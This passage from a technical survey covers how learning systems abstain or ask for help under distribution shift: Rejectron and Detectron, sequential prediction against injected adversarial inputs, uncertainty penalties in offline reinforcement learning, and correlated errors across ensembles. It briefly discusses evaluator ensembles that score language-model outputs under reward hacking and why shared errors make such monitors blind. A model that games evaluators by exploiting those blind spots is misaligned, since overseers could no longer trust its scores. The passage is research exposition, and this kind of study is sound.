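A variant called URejectron ignores the training labels and searches for two rules that agree on every training input but differ on many new ones. Thresholds of 10 and 50 °C both predict a slip at all six training temperatures but differ at 45 °C, so URejectron would reject 45 °C even if the class contained no intervals. Thresholds of 6.5 and 7.5 °C also agree on the training temperatures, so it would reject the two readings of 7 °C too, although the labels at 6 and 8 °C determine the prediction there.

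### Why the learner must see the new inputs

Most classifiers misclassify at least one input, and an adversary who finds such an input can submit it repeatedly. In the earlier example of a door with 20 switches, always predicting "shut" is wrong for at most one setting, but a KWIK learner has to abstain on every untried setting.

Rejectron can do better because it uses the whole batch of test inputs. If 1,000 new inputs are all different settings, no rule in the class contradicts "shut" on more than one of them, so with ε at 0.01 Rejectron answers them all and makes at most one error. If 500 of the inputs are the same untried setting, the rule that the door opens for that setting contradicts "shut" on half the batch, so Rejectron abstains on that setting. A method that evaluates each input separately, using only the training data, would treat the setting like any other untried one, because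 only its repetition is suspicious.

Goldwasser and colleagues showed this with handwritten letters. They trained classifiers on 56,000 images of eight lower-case letters. For one test set, they took a misclassified image of each letter and made 3,000 copies, each with an imperceptible change to one pixel. SelectiveNet, a neural network that learns from the training data when to abstain, had an error rate of 77% on this test set. On a second test set, which mixed in capital letters, its error rate was 0.8%. A basic version of URejectron, which trained a classifier to tell old images from new ones, made few errors and rejected few old images on both test sets with a suitable threshold.

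The method needs a batch of inputs, which limits how an agent can use it. But the guarantee also covers later inputs from the same Q, so the robot could record a new building for a day before starting work there. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) extends Rejectron to sequences of actions.

### How much data the guarantee needs

The amount of data depends on the VC dimension d, here a measure of how flexible the class is. It is 1 for thresholds and 2 for intervals. With probability at least 1 − δ, Rejectron's abstention rate on P is at most ε\* and its error rate on Q is at most 2ε\*, where

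ε\* = √(8d ln(2n)/n) + 8 ln(16/δ)/n

For thresholds and δ = 0.05, with 10,000 inputs from each distribution, abstentions are guaranteed to be at most 9.4% and errors at most 18.7%. With a million from each, these limits fall to 1.1% and 2.2%.

When test data come from the same distribution as the training data, an ordinary learner's error shrinks roughly in proportion to d/n. Here the limit shrinks only in proportion to √(d/n), so a tenfold improvement takes about 100 times as much data instead of ten. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that for some classes no PQ learner can improve on this rate, even with unlimited unlabeled inputs.

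A similar bound holds when an adversary knows the true rule, the algorithm and h, and may replace any part of a batch of ordinary inputs. For thresholds and a batch of 10,000, the learner gives wrong answers on at most 5.4% of the batch, and the unaltered inputs it rejects make up at most 5.4% of the batch.

### A price on abstaining

Some of the extra data is needed because the learner must limit errors on one distribution and abstentions on another. Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, instead assign a fixed penalty c to each abstention, as in Chow's rule, and count errors and abstentions only on the new inputs.

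The learner considers every rule that fits the training data. For each possible choice of where to abstain, it computes the largest total loss it could incur if one of these rules were the true one, then picks the choice with the smallest worst case. The true rule is among those considered, so the actual loss cannot exceed this worst case. The calculation uses only known quantities and doesn't require knowing P, Q or the true rule.

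Across the 1,000 different door settings, answering every time gives a total loss of at most 1, while abstaining every time gives a total loss of 1,000c. The learner does better to answer unless c is below 0.001.

The expected loss per input is at most

cD + 2d log₂(3n)/n

For thresholds and 10,000 inputs, the second term is 0.003. If 5% of crossings are at unfamiliar temperatures and c is 0.1, the bound is 0.005 + 0.003 = 0.008. The learner's guarantee is nearly the same as if someone had told it which crossings were unfamiliar and it had abstained on exactly those.

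D can make a shift look harder than it is. Suppose half of the robot's training data and all of its new data come from cold days, with the same mix of cold temperatures in both. Then D is 0.5 and the bound is 0.053. But each cold-day input is only twice as common as it was in training, so the error rate can at most double. Kalai and Kanade's sharper bound takes this into account and gives 0.006 without any allowance for abstentions.

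### Rejecting a whole batch

An engineer may only need to know whether to keep using a model in a new place. Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, turned Rejectron into a test for this, called Detectron. Rejectron as published handles only two classes, needs about n² training examples for each search, and has no protection against overfitting. Detectron works as follows:

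1. Train a new classifier to match the training labels and to contradict the existing model on a small sample of new inputs. Each contradiction counts for so little that all of them together are worth less than one correct training label.
2. Remove the inputs on which the two differ, and train another classifier on the rest. Stop after five classifiers at most.
3. Record the share of the sample on which any of them contradicted the model.
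4. Do the same with 100 samples of held-out data from the old distribution. Raise an alarm if the share for the new sample is higher than 95% of these results.

Step 4 is necessary because a flexible network can learn to disagree with a model on almost any input. Disagreement therefore indicates a shift only if it is easier to produce on the new inputs than on old ones.

The researchers tested Detectron on new photographs of familiar objects, tissue slides from different hospitals, and heart patients from different health systems. They also tried a version that compares the entropy of the classifiers' pooled predictions. The table shows how often each method detected the shift when given 10 or 50 inputs, at a 5% false alarm rate.

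| Method | Photographs (10 / 50) | Tissue slides (10 / 50) | Heart patients (10 / 50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble, disagreement | 23% / 74% | 10% / 13% | 2% / 32% |
| Deep ensemble, entropy | 33% / 68% | 14% / 82% | 13% / 64% |
| Detectron, disagreement | 37% / 83% | 97% / 96% | 24% / 82% |
| Detectron, entropy | 35% / 92% | 97% / 100% | 45% / 100% |

On ten tissue slides, the ensemble's disagreement detected the shift barely more often than it would have raised a false alarm without a shift, while Detectron almost always detected it. This is good evidence for actively seeking disagreement rather than relying on whatever disagreement an ensemble happens to show. The comparison on heart patients is harder to interpret because Detectron used boosted trees there and the ensembles used small neural networks.

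Detectron depends on when training stops, because classifiers trained for too long contradict the model on nearly all inputs, and the difference between old and new inputs disappears. Ginsberg and colleagues also warn that the test may miss harmful shifts when the class of models is underspecified. The threshold rules show how a poorly chosen class can hide a shift, since no threshold that fits the training data would contradict h at 45 °C.

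Theorists study a similar problem called testable learning with distribution shift, or TDS learning. The learner may refuse the whole test distribution, but it must accept if the distribution hasn't changed, and it must make few errors whenever it accepts. According to *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Goel, Shetty and Vasilyan, 2024), earlier efficient algorithms compared averages of the inputs and of their products, and could refuse a test set because of a tiny shift. The paper's algorithms tolerate a shift, measured in total variation distance, roughly as large as their allowed error rate. They do this by discarding regions where test inputs are far more common than they would be under the training distribution.

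### The cost of the search

Rejectron relies on a procedure that finds the best-fitting rule for any set of labels, which can be impractically slow even for simple classes of rules. The efficient algorithms avoid this by assuming a particular training distribution, such as a bell-shaped one.

*Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach to more classes. One consists of rules that join several lists of conditions with "or", such as "slip if the floor is shiny and freezing, or steep and wet". For N yes-or-no features and s lists, the paper reduces the running time from roughly N^√s to N^(log² s), ignoring constants and smaller factors in the exponents. But this result assumes every combination of features is equally common in training, which is rarely true of real data.

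### Labels that only nearly follow a rule

PQ learning becomes harder when no rule in the class is exactly right, even if one comes close. Suppose the best rule is wrong on a share η of both the old data, P, and the new data, Q. Goldwasser and colleagues show that no learner can guarantee that its error rate on Q and its abstention rate on P are both below √(η/8), which is about 3.5% when η is 1%.

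Chandrasekaran and colleagues give the best known limit for efficient algorithms. They take the rule with the smallest total error on the old and new data, and call its two error rates λ_train and λ_test. If the learner may abstain on a share r of the old data, then

error rate on Q ≤ λ_test + (λ_train + λ_min)/r + ε

where λ_min is the lowest training error of any rule in the class. If all three error rates are 0.1% and r is 5%, the limit is 4.1% plus ε. If r is 1%, it is 20.1% plus ε. A learner that rarely abstains can therefore turn a slight mismatch into many errors.

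In the temperature example, the best threshold has no errors on the training data but is wrong on 20% of the new readings. The limit is then 20% plus ε, so the theorem still holds but no longer protects the robot.

### Sequences with injected inputs

An agent often has to respond to each input before it sees the next, so it cannot examine them as a batch. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) studies this setting over T rounds. In each round, the input is either drawn from a fixed distribution or injected by an adversary. The learner answers or abstains (⊥), then sees the right answer. It never learns which inputs the adversary injected.

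A wrong answer always counts against the learner, but an abstention counts only if the input was clean. The adversary may inject any number of inputs, but it can't falsify the labels, which always follow one true rule in the class.

KWIK gives no useful bound on abstentions when the rules are thresholds on a continuous scale, such as temperature. An adversary can keep presenting temperatures on which the thresholds that still fit the data disagree, so a learner that must never be wrong may have to keep abstaining forever. Goel and colleagues allow a few mistakes and assume that the learner knows the distribution of clean inputs.

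The method is simple for thresholds. The thresholds that still fit the observations lie in a gap, and the robot can calculate the probability p that a clean reading falls into it. A reading that falls into the gap splits it in two, and the correct answer determines which part remains. The robot predicts the answer that would leave the more probable part. If it is wrong, the less probable part remains, so each mistake at least halves p.

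With T = 10,000, p is below 1/10,000 after at most 14 mistakes. The robot then abstains on every reading in the gap, and the expected number of clean readings it abstains on in the whole run is at most one. For a general class with VC dimension d, the total number of mistakes and abstentions on clean inputs grows no faster than d² log T.

Agents rarely know the distribution of clean inputs, and they can't simply estimate it from past inputs if most of those were injected. Yu and Blanchard (2026), in *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, show that learning is still possible without this knowledge. Their algorithm runs a separate learner for every subset of rounds up to a certain size, each of which treats its subset as clean. At least one must be right, and a voting procedure combines their answers. For any α from 0 to 1/3, and ignoring constant factors, the algorithm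 makes at most

T^(3α) mistakes and d² (log T)^(5/3) T^(1−α) clean abstentions

where the second limit holds on average. At α = 1/4, both grow roughly as T^(3/4), so their share of all rounds approaches zero. But at T = 10,000, the limit on abstentions exceeds the number of rounds for every α, even with d = 1 and without the constants. The number of separate learners is also astronomically large. The result shows that learning is possible in principle, not that an agent could use this algorithm.

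Yu and Blanchard also prove a lower bound. For some class with a VC dimension of only 1, and for any learner and any α from 0 to 1, there is an adversary that forces either

at least T^α/32 mistakes or at least T^(1−α)/2 clean abstentions

on average. The table evaluates this at T = 10,000.

| α | Mistakes | Clean abstentions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 5,000 |
| 1/4 | 0.31 | 500 |
| 1/2 | 3.1 | 50 |
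| 3/4 | 31 | 5 |

A learner that guarantees an average of fewer than 3.1 mistakes must therefore make at least 50 clean abstentions against some adversary. To average fewer than 0.03 mistakes, it would have to abstain on at least half of all rounds. The robot that knew its clean distribution made at most 14 mistakes and about one clean abstention. Without that knowledge, a learner that allows 14 mistakes on the class used in the proof must make about 11 clean abstentions.

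For classes with a VC dimension of 1, an algorithm from Goel and colleagues matches this trade-off up to constant and logarithmic factors. For larger classes, a gap remains between the upper and lower bounds.

The upper bound for general classes also assumes that the adversary fixes its injected inputs in advance. An adaptive adversary chooses them after seeing the learner's earlier responses. Yu and Blanchard prove similar guarantees against adaptive adversaries for some classes, including linear classifiers, but leave open whether such guarantees are possible for every class with a finite VC dimension. The open case matters in practice because an attacker can often watch how an agent responds.

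## What changes when the agent's own actions decide what it meets next?

The learners discussed so far received their inputs from a fixed source or an adversary. An agent's actions help determine its next inputs, so it can cause a distribution shift just by changing its behavior.

Suppose a robot imitates a human driver and takes the wrong action in a fraction ε of the situations the human meets. One wrong action can take it somewhere the human never went, where it may keep making mistakes until the run ends. A run of T steps has T chances for a first mistake, and each can lead to at most T mistakes, so the expected total is at most T²ε. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) credits this bound to Ross and Bagnell. If ε is 0.1% and T is 100, the bound is 10 expected mistakes per run, compared with 0.1 if the robot only met the human's situations.

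### Why planning finds the model's errors

A planner uses a world-model to predict the result of each possible plan and picks the plan with the best predicted result. Suppose the delivery robot can take one of three routes, and a delivery earns between 0 and 20 points.

| Route | Predictions of the three models | Average | Disagreement (highest minus lowest) | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 9, 10, 11 | 10 | 2 | 10 |
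| Courtyard | 6, 12, 18 | 12 | 12 | 3 |
| Tunnel | 2, 8, 14 | 8 | 12 | 17 |

The average prediction is 9 points too high for the courtyard and 9 too low for the tunnel, so the errors cancel out over the three routes. But the planner picks the courtyard because the prediction for that route is too high.

The more plans an agent compares, the more it tends to overestimate the one it chooses. Suppose several routes are all worth 10 points, and each prediction is independently 3 points too high or 3 too low, with equal probability. With three routes, the highest prediction is 13 unless all three are too low, which has a probability of 1/8. An agent that picks the route with the highest prediction therefore overestimates it by 2.25 points on average, although no single route's prediction is biased. With ten routes, the average overestimate is almost exactly 3 points.

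*Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Ball et al., 2021) describes this as a common failure of agents that plan with learned models. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that such a model may "hallucinate profitable transitions" in regions where it has no data.

An agent that learns from its own actions tends to correct its overestimates, but its underestimates can last forever. If the robot can learn from its deliveries, it will soon find out that the courtyard is worth only 3 points and switch to the corridor. It will never find out about the tunnel, because it has no reason to try a route with a low prediction.

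### Exploring what the model doesn't know

Rmax solves the second problem by assuming that anything unknown is as good as possible. Walsh, Hewlett and Morrison describe in *Blending Autonomous Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning* how to build such an agent from two KWIK learners, one that predicts the next situation and one that predicts the reward. Wherever a learner returns ⊥, the planner assumes the action earns the highest possible reward, Rmax, forever. The best plan then often leads to an unknown situation, where the agent observes what happens.

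In the example, we can treat a disagreement above 5 as ⊥ and set Rmax to 20. The courtyard and the tunnel then both score 20, so the robot tries each once. It earns 3 points on one delivery and 17 on each of the others, for a total of 1,686 points in 100 deliveries, compared with 1,000 if it always took the corridor.

A limit on the number of ⊥s also limits the number of poor decisions. Suppose the two learners together return ⊥ at most B times, and divide the agent's life into stretches of H steps. In each stretch, there are two cases:

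- The plan is unlikely to reach an unknown situation. The model is then accurate almost everywhere the plan goes. The plan must be close to the best one, because optimism never makes a good plan look worse than it is.
- The plan has a probability of at least p of reaching an unknown situation. The agent may do badly, but it has a good chance of using up one of its B ⊥s.

On average, the second case can occur in at most B/p stretches, or HB/p steps. With B = 50, H = 20 and p = 0.1, the agent makes poor decisions on at most about 10,000 steps, however long it runs.

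The bound is useful only if B is small. The earlier door with 20 switches could take an exploring agent about a million attempts to open, but Walsh and colleagues point out that a teacher can show the right setting once. Their agent explores where its learners return ⊥ and trusts their predictions elsewhere, even though some may be wrong. Before each attempt, it tells the teacher how much reward it expects. The teacher gives a demonstration only if the teacher would earn clearly more, since an agent that expects too much discovers its error without help.

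### Staying close to the data

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns how to act from a fixed record of past actions and their results. It can't test the courtyard before it starts work, so an optimistic agent would go there with nothing to correct its mistake. Two methods from 2020 instead treat the unknown as bad.

MOReL, by Kidambi and colleagues, ends an imagined trajectory with a negative reward if it reaches a situation where the ensemble's predictions differ too much. *MOPO* (2020) lets the trajectory continue but subtracts a penalty from the reward at each step:

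penalized reward = predicted reward − λ × uncertainty

In the route example, MOReL with a disagreement limit of 5 would rule out the courtyard and the tunnel. If the penalty uses disagreement, the corridor scores 10 − 2λ and the courtyard 12 − 12λ, so the robot chooses the corridor if λ is above 0.2. With either method, the robot misses the tunnel, which is the best route.

In the theory behind these methods, a plan's penalized score is a lower limit on its true value if the penalty is at least as large as the amount by which the model's errors could overstate that value. A plan that scores 8 will then earn at least 8 on average. With λ = 1, the three routes score 8, 0 and −4, all below their true values. With λ = 0.5, the courtyard scores 6 but is worth only 3, so the score is no longer a lower limit. In practice, nobody knows the model's errors, so both methods use the ensemble's uncertainty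 instead.

MOReL and MOPO also measure different kinds of uncertainty. According to Lu and colleagues, MOReL uses the largest difference between any two members' predictions, while MOPO uses the largest amount of noise that any member predicts. The first measures disagreement, but the second is meant to measure randomness in the outcomes. *MOPO* nevertheless reports that either penalty was much better than none, and that noise estimates worked about as well as disagreement on standard tasks and better on tasks that required unfamiliar behavior. Jiménez and colleagues found that networks' noise estimates include some of their systematic error, which may explain why the noise penalty did as well as it did.

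### Does the penalty find the errors that matter?

Lu and colleagues compared these penalties on simulated walking and running robots. In one test, they trained an ensemble on data from one way of controlling a robot and measured its errors on data from others. In a harder test, they trained policies (rules for choosing actions) inside the model without a penalty. They kept the five whose performance the model overestimated most, then replayed the steps the model had predicted for them in the real simulator. The table shows the rank correlation between each penalty and the model's actual error.

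| Penalty | HalfCheetah, other data | HalfCheetah, exploited model | Hopper, other data | Hopper, exploited model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble's total standard deviation | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Largest difference between members (MOReL) | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Largest noise estimate (MOPO) | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| One member compared with the rest (KL divergence) | 0.03 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 0.22 |

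On HalfCheetah, the three better penalties became noticeably worse at ranking errors once a policy had exploited the model. Ranking errors after exploitation matters most for a planner, because the planner will act on those errors. The penalties did not get worse on Hopper, so the size of the drop depends on the task.

The penalties tracked prediction errors better than they tracked distance from the training data. When a random step from the 10% with the largest errors was compared with a random step from the rest, the ensemble's standard deviation was higher for the high-error step 90% of the time. For the 10% of steps furthest from the training data, the figure was 79%. A policy trained with such a penalty can therefore go somewhere new if the model still predicts well there, and Lu and colleagues suggest this may explain some of these methods' success. But the worst 1% of errors were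 hard to isolate. On average across thresholds, only about a quarter of the flagged steps were among them.

The best penalty size also varied greatly. Lu and colleagues searched for the best settings on 12 data sets. For six of them, the best penalty found was the ensemble's standard deviation, with the best λ ranging from 0.99 to 37.28. Tuning each data set separately raised the average benchmark score from 34.2 for MOPO to 65.2. A single setting for all 12, which adjusted λ automatically during training, reached 49.0. Separate tuning would be hard for an agent without a simulator.

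Recent work still faces this problem. *UNIQ* (2026) uses conformal calibration to rescale an ensemble's disagreement, because the size of that disagreement depends on the task. *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026) notes that inaccurate uncertainty estimates often make penalized policies perform worse. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains several policies with different degrees of caution instead of choosing one penalty, then chooses among them in each situation once the agent can learn from its own experience.

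### When a mistake can't be undone

Rmax earned 1,686 points in the example because a bad delivery lost it only a few points. If the courtyard hides an open stairwell, the robot could be wrecked on its first trip there. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) describe a similar problem called "Heaven or Hell". One action leads to high reward forever, the other leads to low reward forever, and nothing indicates which is which. Whether it is optimistic or pessimistic, an agent can only guess unless it has some further assumption or source of help.

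#### Asking a mentor in unfamiliar situations

Plaut and colleagues let the agent ask a mentor, who shows what they would do in the current situation. The agent follows this rule:

1. A default learner, which tries to predict the mentor's actions, proposes an action.
2. The agent searches its stored examples for a situation within distance ε of the current one where the mentor took that same action.
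3. If it finds one, it takes the action. Otherwise, it asks the mentor, copies the mentor's action and stores the example.

It also asks at random from time to time, which gives the default learner more data.

The default learner may still be wrong in a familiar situation, but the mentor has taken the same action in a nearby one. The paper assumes "local generalization", meaning that reusing the mentor's action in a situation at distance ε adds at most Lε to the probability of a catastrophe, for some constant L. If L is 1 and ε is 0.001, 20 such mistakes add at most 2 percentage points. A smaller ε makes the agent safer but requires more examples to cover the space of situations.

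With a suitable ε, the number of questions and the agent's regret (the reward it loses relative to the mentor) both grow more slowly than the number of steps T. Ignoring constants and logarithms, both are at most

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))

where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. This guarantee doesn't require that the agent can recover from its mistakes, or that it ever meets exactly the same situation twice. But the growth is barely slower than T unless n is small.

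| Dimensions n | Exponent | Limit as a share of 1,000,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/4 | 3% |
| 2 | 5/6 | 10% |
| 10 | 21/22 | 53% |

The mentor's policy must also be in the class that the default learner considers, and the agent must measure distances perfectly. Plaut and colleagues compare the second requirement to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs. A camera image of ice may be only 0.01 from an image of a wet floor, while the probability of a crash is 0.9 higher on the ice. L would then have to be at least 90, which makes the guarantee almost useless. The robot would need a description of its situation that puts ice and wet floors far apart, perhaps by including temperature.

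#### Asking when probable models of the demonstrator disagree

Cohen and colleagues use disagreement instead of distance. Their agent imitates a demonstrator and assigns a probability to every model of how the demonstrator chooses actions. It ranks the models from most to least probable and keeps each one whose probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and every model ranked above it. The agent then takes each action with the lowest probability that any of the kept models gives it, and asks the demonstrator with the remaining probability.

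| Model of the demonstrator | Probability of the model | Drive | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| B | 0.36 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| C | 0.04 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

With α = 0.05, the robot ignores model C because 0.04 is less than 0.05 × 1. It drives with probability 0.6, stops with probability 0.3 and asks with probability 0.1. With α = 0.01, it also considers C, so the probability of driving falls to 0.2 and the probability of asking rises to 0.5.

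As in KWIK, randomness alone doesn't make the robot ask. If every model gave driving and stopping a 50% chance each, the robot would choose between them at random and never ask.

The rule is safe as long as the true model is among those the agent takes seriously. If the demonstrator would never take an action, the true model gives it zero probability, so the lowest probability is also zero and the agent never takes that action unaided. The true model stays in this group throughout the run with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is its starting probability. Cohen and colleagues also prove that the agent asks for help less and less often, and that events that would be sufficiently unlikely with the demonstrator in control stay unlikely with the agent in control. The environment can be of any kind and never has to restart.

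The theorems assume that the true model is in the class, and α must be well below w, which is usually unknown. The limit on questions is extremely loose. With two actions, w = 0.001 and α = 0.00001, the sum of the cubed probabilities of asking is at most about 5 × 10¹⁹. The method did far better in a small simulation of a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three clients. The imitator considered 531,441 models and asked roughly 487 times in 32,768 steps, of which about 12,300 required a recommendation. Clients leave if the recommendations stop matching their tastes, but none left in any of the 20 runs.

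#### Stopping partway through a task

An agent that can't consult a demonstrator while it works may still have recordings of one. *Learning When to Stop* considers an agent that has full demonstrations from its training environment. Its recordings from the new environment show which situations the expert met, but not what the expert did. For example, a car maker might have steering data from one city but only dashcam videos from another.

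Its algorithm, SeqRejectron, picks one policy that fits all the demonstrations, then a small set of other policies, called validators, that also fit them. The agent follows its policy as long as every validator would take the same action, and stops at the first disagreement.

A symmetry argument shows why a few validators are enough. Suppose we draw K validators and one challenger at random from the same collection of policies. Each of these K + 1 policies is equally likely to be the first to disagree with the agent, so the challenger disagrees before all the validators at most 1/(K + 1) of the time. With 19 validators, that is 5%. The paper uses game theory to choose how validators are drawn and extend this guarantee to every policy that fits the demonstrations, including the expert's. The agent will therefore usually stop before it first departs from what the expert would do.

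The guarantee bounds how often the agent stops in the training environment and how much extra loss it accumulates before stopping in the new one, measured as a fraction of the largest possible total. With n demonstrations and n recordings, both bounds shrink roughly as √(log|Π|/n), where |Π| is the number of policies in the class. Applying Rejectron separately to each of H steps would require about H² times as much data. Even so, with 1,000 possible policies and 140 validators, the theorem requires about 39,000 demonstrations to guarantee with 95% confidence that the agent stops in at most 5% of training runs.

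SeqRejectron assumes that the same expert produced both sets of data and that the expert's policy is in the policy class. The second assumption fails if, for example, a human driver slows down on ice because she feels the wheels slide, since no policy that sees only camera images can match her. The paper extends the guarantee to such cases, but the guarantee weakens as the best available policy becomes more likely to depart from the expert's at least once in a run. If that policy had an independent 1% chance of departing at each step, it would do so in 63% of 100-step runs.

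The agent can also stop too late, for example if the car is already skidding when a human expert takes over. The paper therefore gives a second guarantee for policies that choose actions partly at random. It limits how much worse the whole trip, including the part after the expert takes over, can be than if the expert had driven all the way.

#### Abstaining with nobody to ask

*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) studies an agent that has neither a mentor nor recordings. For each input, the agent either abstains and earns 0, or follows an existing policy that earns at most 1 but may lose any amount. The policy is known to be beneficial on one fully familiar input, and its reward changes by at most L per unit of distance between inputs. When the agent abstains, it gets no information about what the policy would have earned.

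Some caution is provably necessary. If the average distance of inputs from the familiar one is infinite, an agent that always acts on its first input can have an infinite expected loss. This result applies to many standard algorithms because they begin by trying every action once.

Caution isn't always enough. Suppose every input in a run of 1,000 is at a distance of 1,000, and L is 1. The policy might earn 1 point every time, or it might lose 999 every time. An agent that acts even once risks losing 999 points, while an agent that never acts gives up 1,000 points in the first case. No algorithm can guarantee a loss that grows more slowly than the length of the run in both cases.

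The algorithm uses optimism close to the familiar input and pessimism far from it. It abstains on every input farther than about ln T from the familiar one, where T is the length of the run. It divides the region inside that limit into small cells and acts in each one until its observations show, with high confidence, that acting there is harmful. Since ln T grows slowly, no single mistake can ruin the whole run. For a run of a million inputs, the limit is about 14, so one mistake loses at most about 14L points.

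If all inputs come independently from one fixed distribution, the expected regret (the shortfall compared with always making the better choice) grows more slowly than T. The algorithm must know L and the amount of noise in the rewards, and abstaining must always be safe. The algorithm never revisits its decision to abstain beyond the limit, so if the tunnel lies outside, the robot will never use it during the run, however good it is.

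## What can disagreement reveal when all the models share an error?

On a sheet of ice with a true grip of 0.10, the delivery robot's three models predict 0.49, 0.50 and 0.52. This is a shared error, a mistake that every model in an ensemble makes on the same input. Disagreement cannot reveal a shared error, so its value as a warning depends on how often models make the same mistakes and whether engineers can make that less likely.

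### Why the shared part cancels

We can write each model's prediction for an input as

prediction = truth + shared error + individual error

On the ice, the shared error is the average error, about 0.40, and the individual errors are about −0.01, 0 and 0.02. Subtracting one prediction from another removes both the truth and the shared error:

0.52 − 0.49 = (0.10 + 0.40 + 0.02) − (0.10 + 0.40 − 0.01) = 0.03

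The three models could make the same predictions for a wet floor with a true grip of 0.50, where they would have no shared error. Every measure of disagreement compares the models' predictions with each other or with their average, so it would have the same value for both floors.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out the consequences for evaluators, which are models that score a language model's responses. Suppose J evaluators have shared errors with variance C and individual errors with variance U, all independent and with a mean of zero. If disagreement is the variance of the scores around their average, then

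variance of the average score's error = C + U/J

average disagreement = U(J − 1)/J

The table applies this to three evaluators.

| Shared variance C | Individual variance U | Variance of the average's error | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 | 0 |

A single evaluator is equally accurate in all three rows, but the ensemble whose members disagree most has the most accurate average. Engineers who trusted the ensemble with the least disagreement would pick the one with the least accurate average.

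Adding members to an ensemble reduces only the errors that the members don't share. If any two members' errors have a correlation of ρ, averaging J members reduces error as much as averaging J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ) independent ones. With ρ = 0.5, ten members are equivalent to 1.8 independent ones, and no number of members is equivalent to more than two.

More sophisticated statistics can't recover the shared error either. Afrin and Shihab prove this by describing a second world with identical scores. They add any quantity h that varies between responses to each response's true quality and subtract it from the shared error. The changes cancel, so the scores and anything calculated from them stay the same. Telling the two worlds apart requires a separate measure of the truth or an assumption about the structure of the errors. Realizability is such an assumption, which is why agreement within a KWIK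 learner's hypothesis class is reliable only if the class contains the true rule.

### Programs written independently

Decades ago, software engineers tried to catch errors by looking for disagreement between programs. In N-version programming, separate teams write N programs from the same specification, and the system compares their outputs and usually follows the majority. Some systems instead stopped when the programs disagreed. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed by more than a threshold. A Swedish railway system turned its signals red when its programs disagreed.

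Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a simple anti-missile program, which decided from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. After each version had passed 200 random tests, Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million more and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

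Six of the 27 programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the 126 that independence predicts. The published counts imply the following averages for programs picked at random.

| Event | Failures per million tests | Prediction if failures were independent |
|---|---|---|
| One program fails | 702 | 702 |
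| Two programs both fail | 13 | 0.4 |
| At least two of three programs fail | 37 | 1.1 |

Following the majority of three programs would have cut failures by a factor of about 19. If the programs had failed independently, the factor would have been more than 600. Comparing two programs would have exposed at least 98% of the failures of either one. Disagreement was therefore a good signal here, but engineers who assumed independence would have greatly overestimated the safety it provided.

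About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong results in borderline cases because of rounding. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, not only when it is 0. Knight and Leveson did not trace the shared faults to the specification or to shared teaching. Programs from the two universities failed together, and the program by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with others.

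The experiment covered one small problem, and Knight and Leveson do not conclude that N-version programming never works. Their later *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* describes the experiment as a test of one aspect of the method, whether versions fail independently. The question is topical again because language models have made extra versions of a program cheap to produce, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) points out.

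### Some inputs are hard for everyone

Programmers who never talk to each other can still make the same mistakes, because some inputs are harder to handle than others. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, express this with a function θ(x), the share of all possible programmers whose program would fail on the input x. Two programs chosen at random both fail on x with probability θ(x)². If p is the average of θ over all inputs, then

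probability that both fail = average of θ² = p² + variance of θ

Two programs fail independently only if every input is equally hard, in which case they fail together with probability p², where p is the probability that a single program fails. Suppose each input in a hard 1% makes half of all programs fail, and the remaining inputs cause no failures. On average, a single program then fails on 0.5% of inputs, and two programs fail together on 0.25%, which is 100 times the 0.0025% expected if failures were independent.

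The same function shows when disagreement stops being a useful signal. If only two outputs are possible, two programs disagree about x with probability 2θ(1 − θ).

| Share of programs that fail on the input | Probability that two programs disagree |
|---|---|
| 10% | 18% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 18% |
| 100% | 0% |

Disagreement is greatest on inputs of moderate difficulty. It is no more common on an input that 90% of programs get wrong than on one that 90% get right.

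Adding programs can make a majority vote less accurate. If 60% of programs fail on each of the hardest 1% of inputs and none fail on the rest, a single program fails on an average of 0.60% of all inputs, and a vote among three fails on 0.65%. The vote's failure rate approaches 1% as the number of programs grows.

Knight and Leveson suggest that faults shared by several programs may be the most likely to survive testing. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* studies the resulting trade-off, in which debugging makes each program more reliable but may also make the programs more alike.

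### Shared errors in AI models

Language models show a similar pattern. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong.

| Collection of results | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected from random wrong answers |
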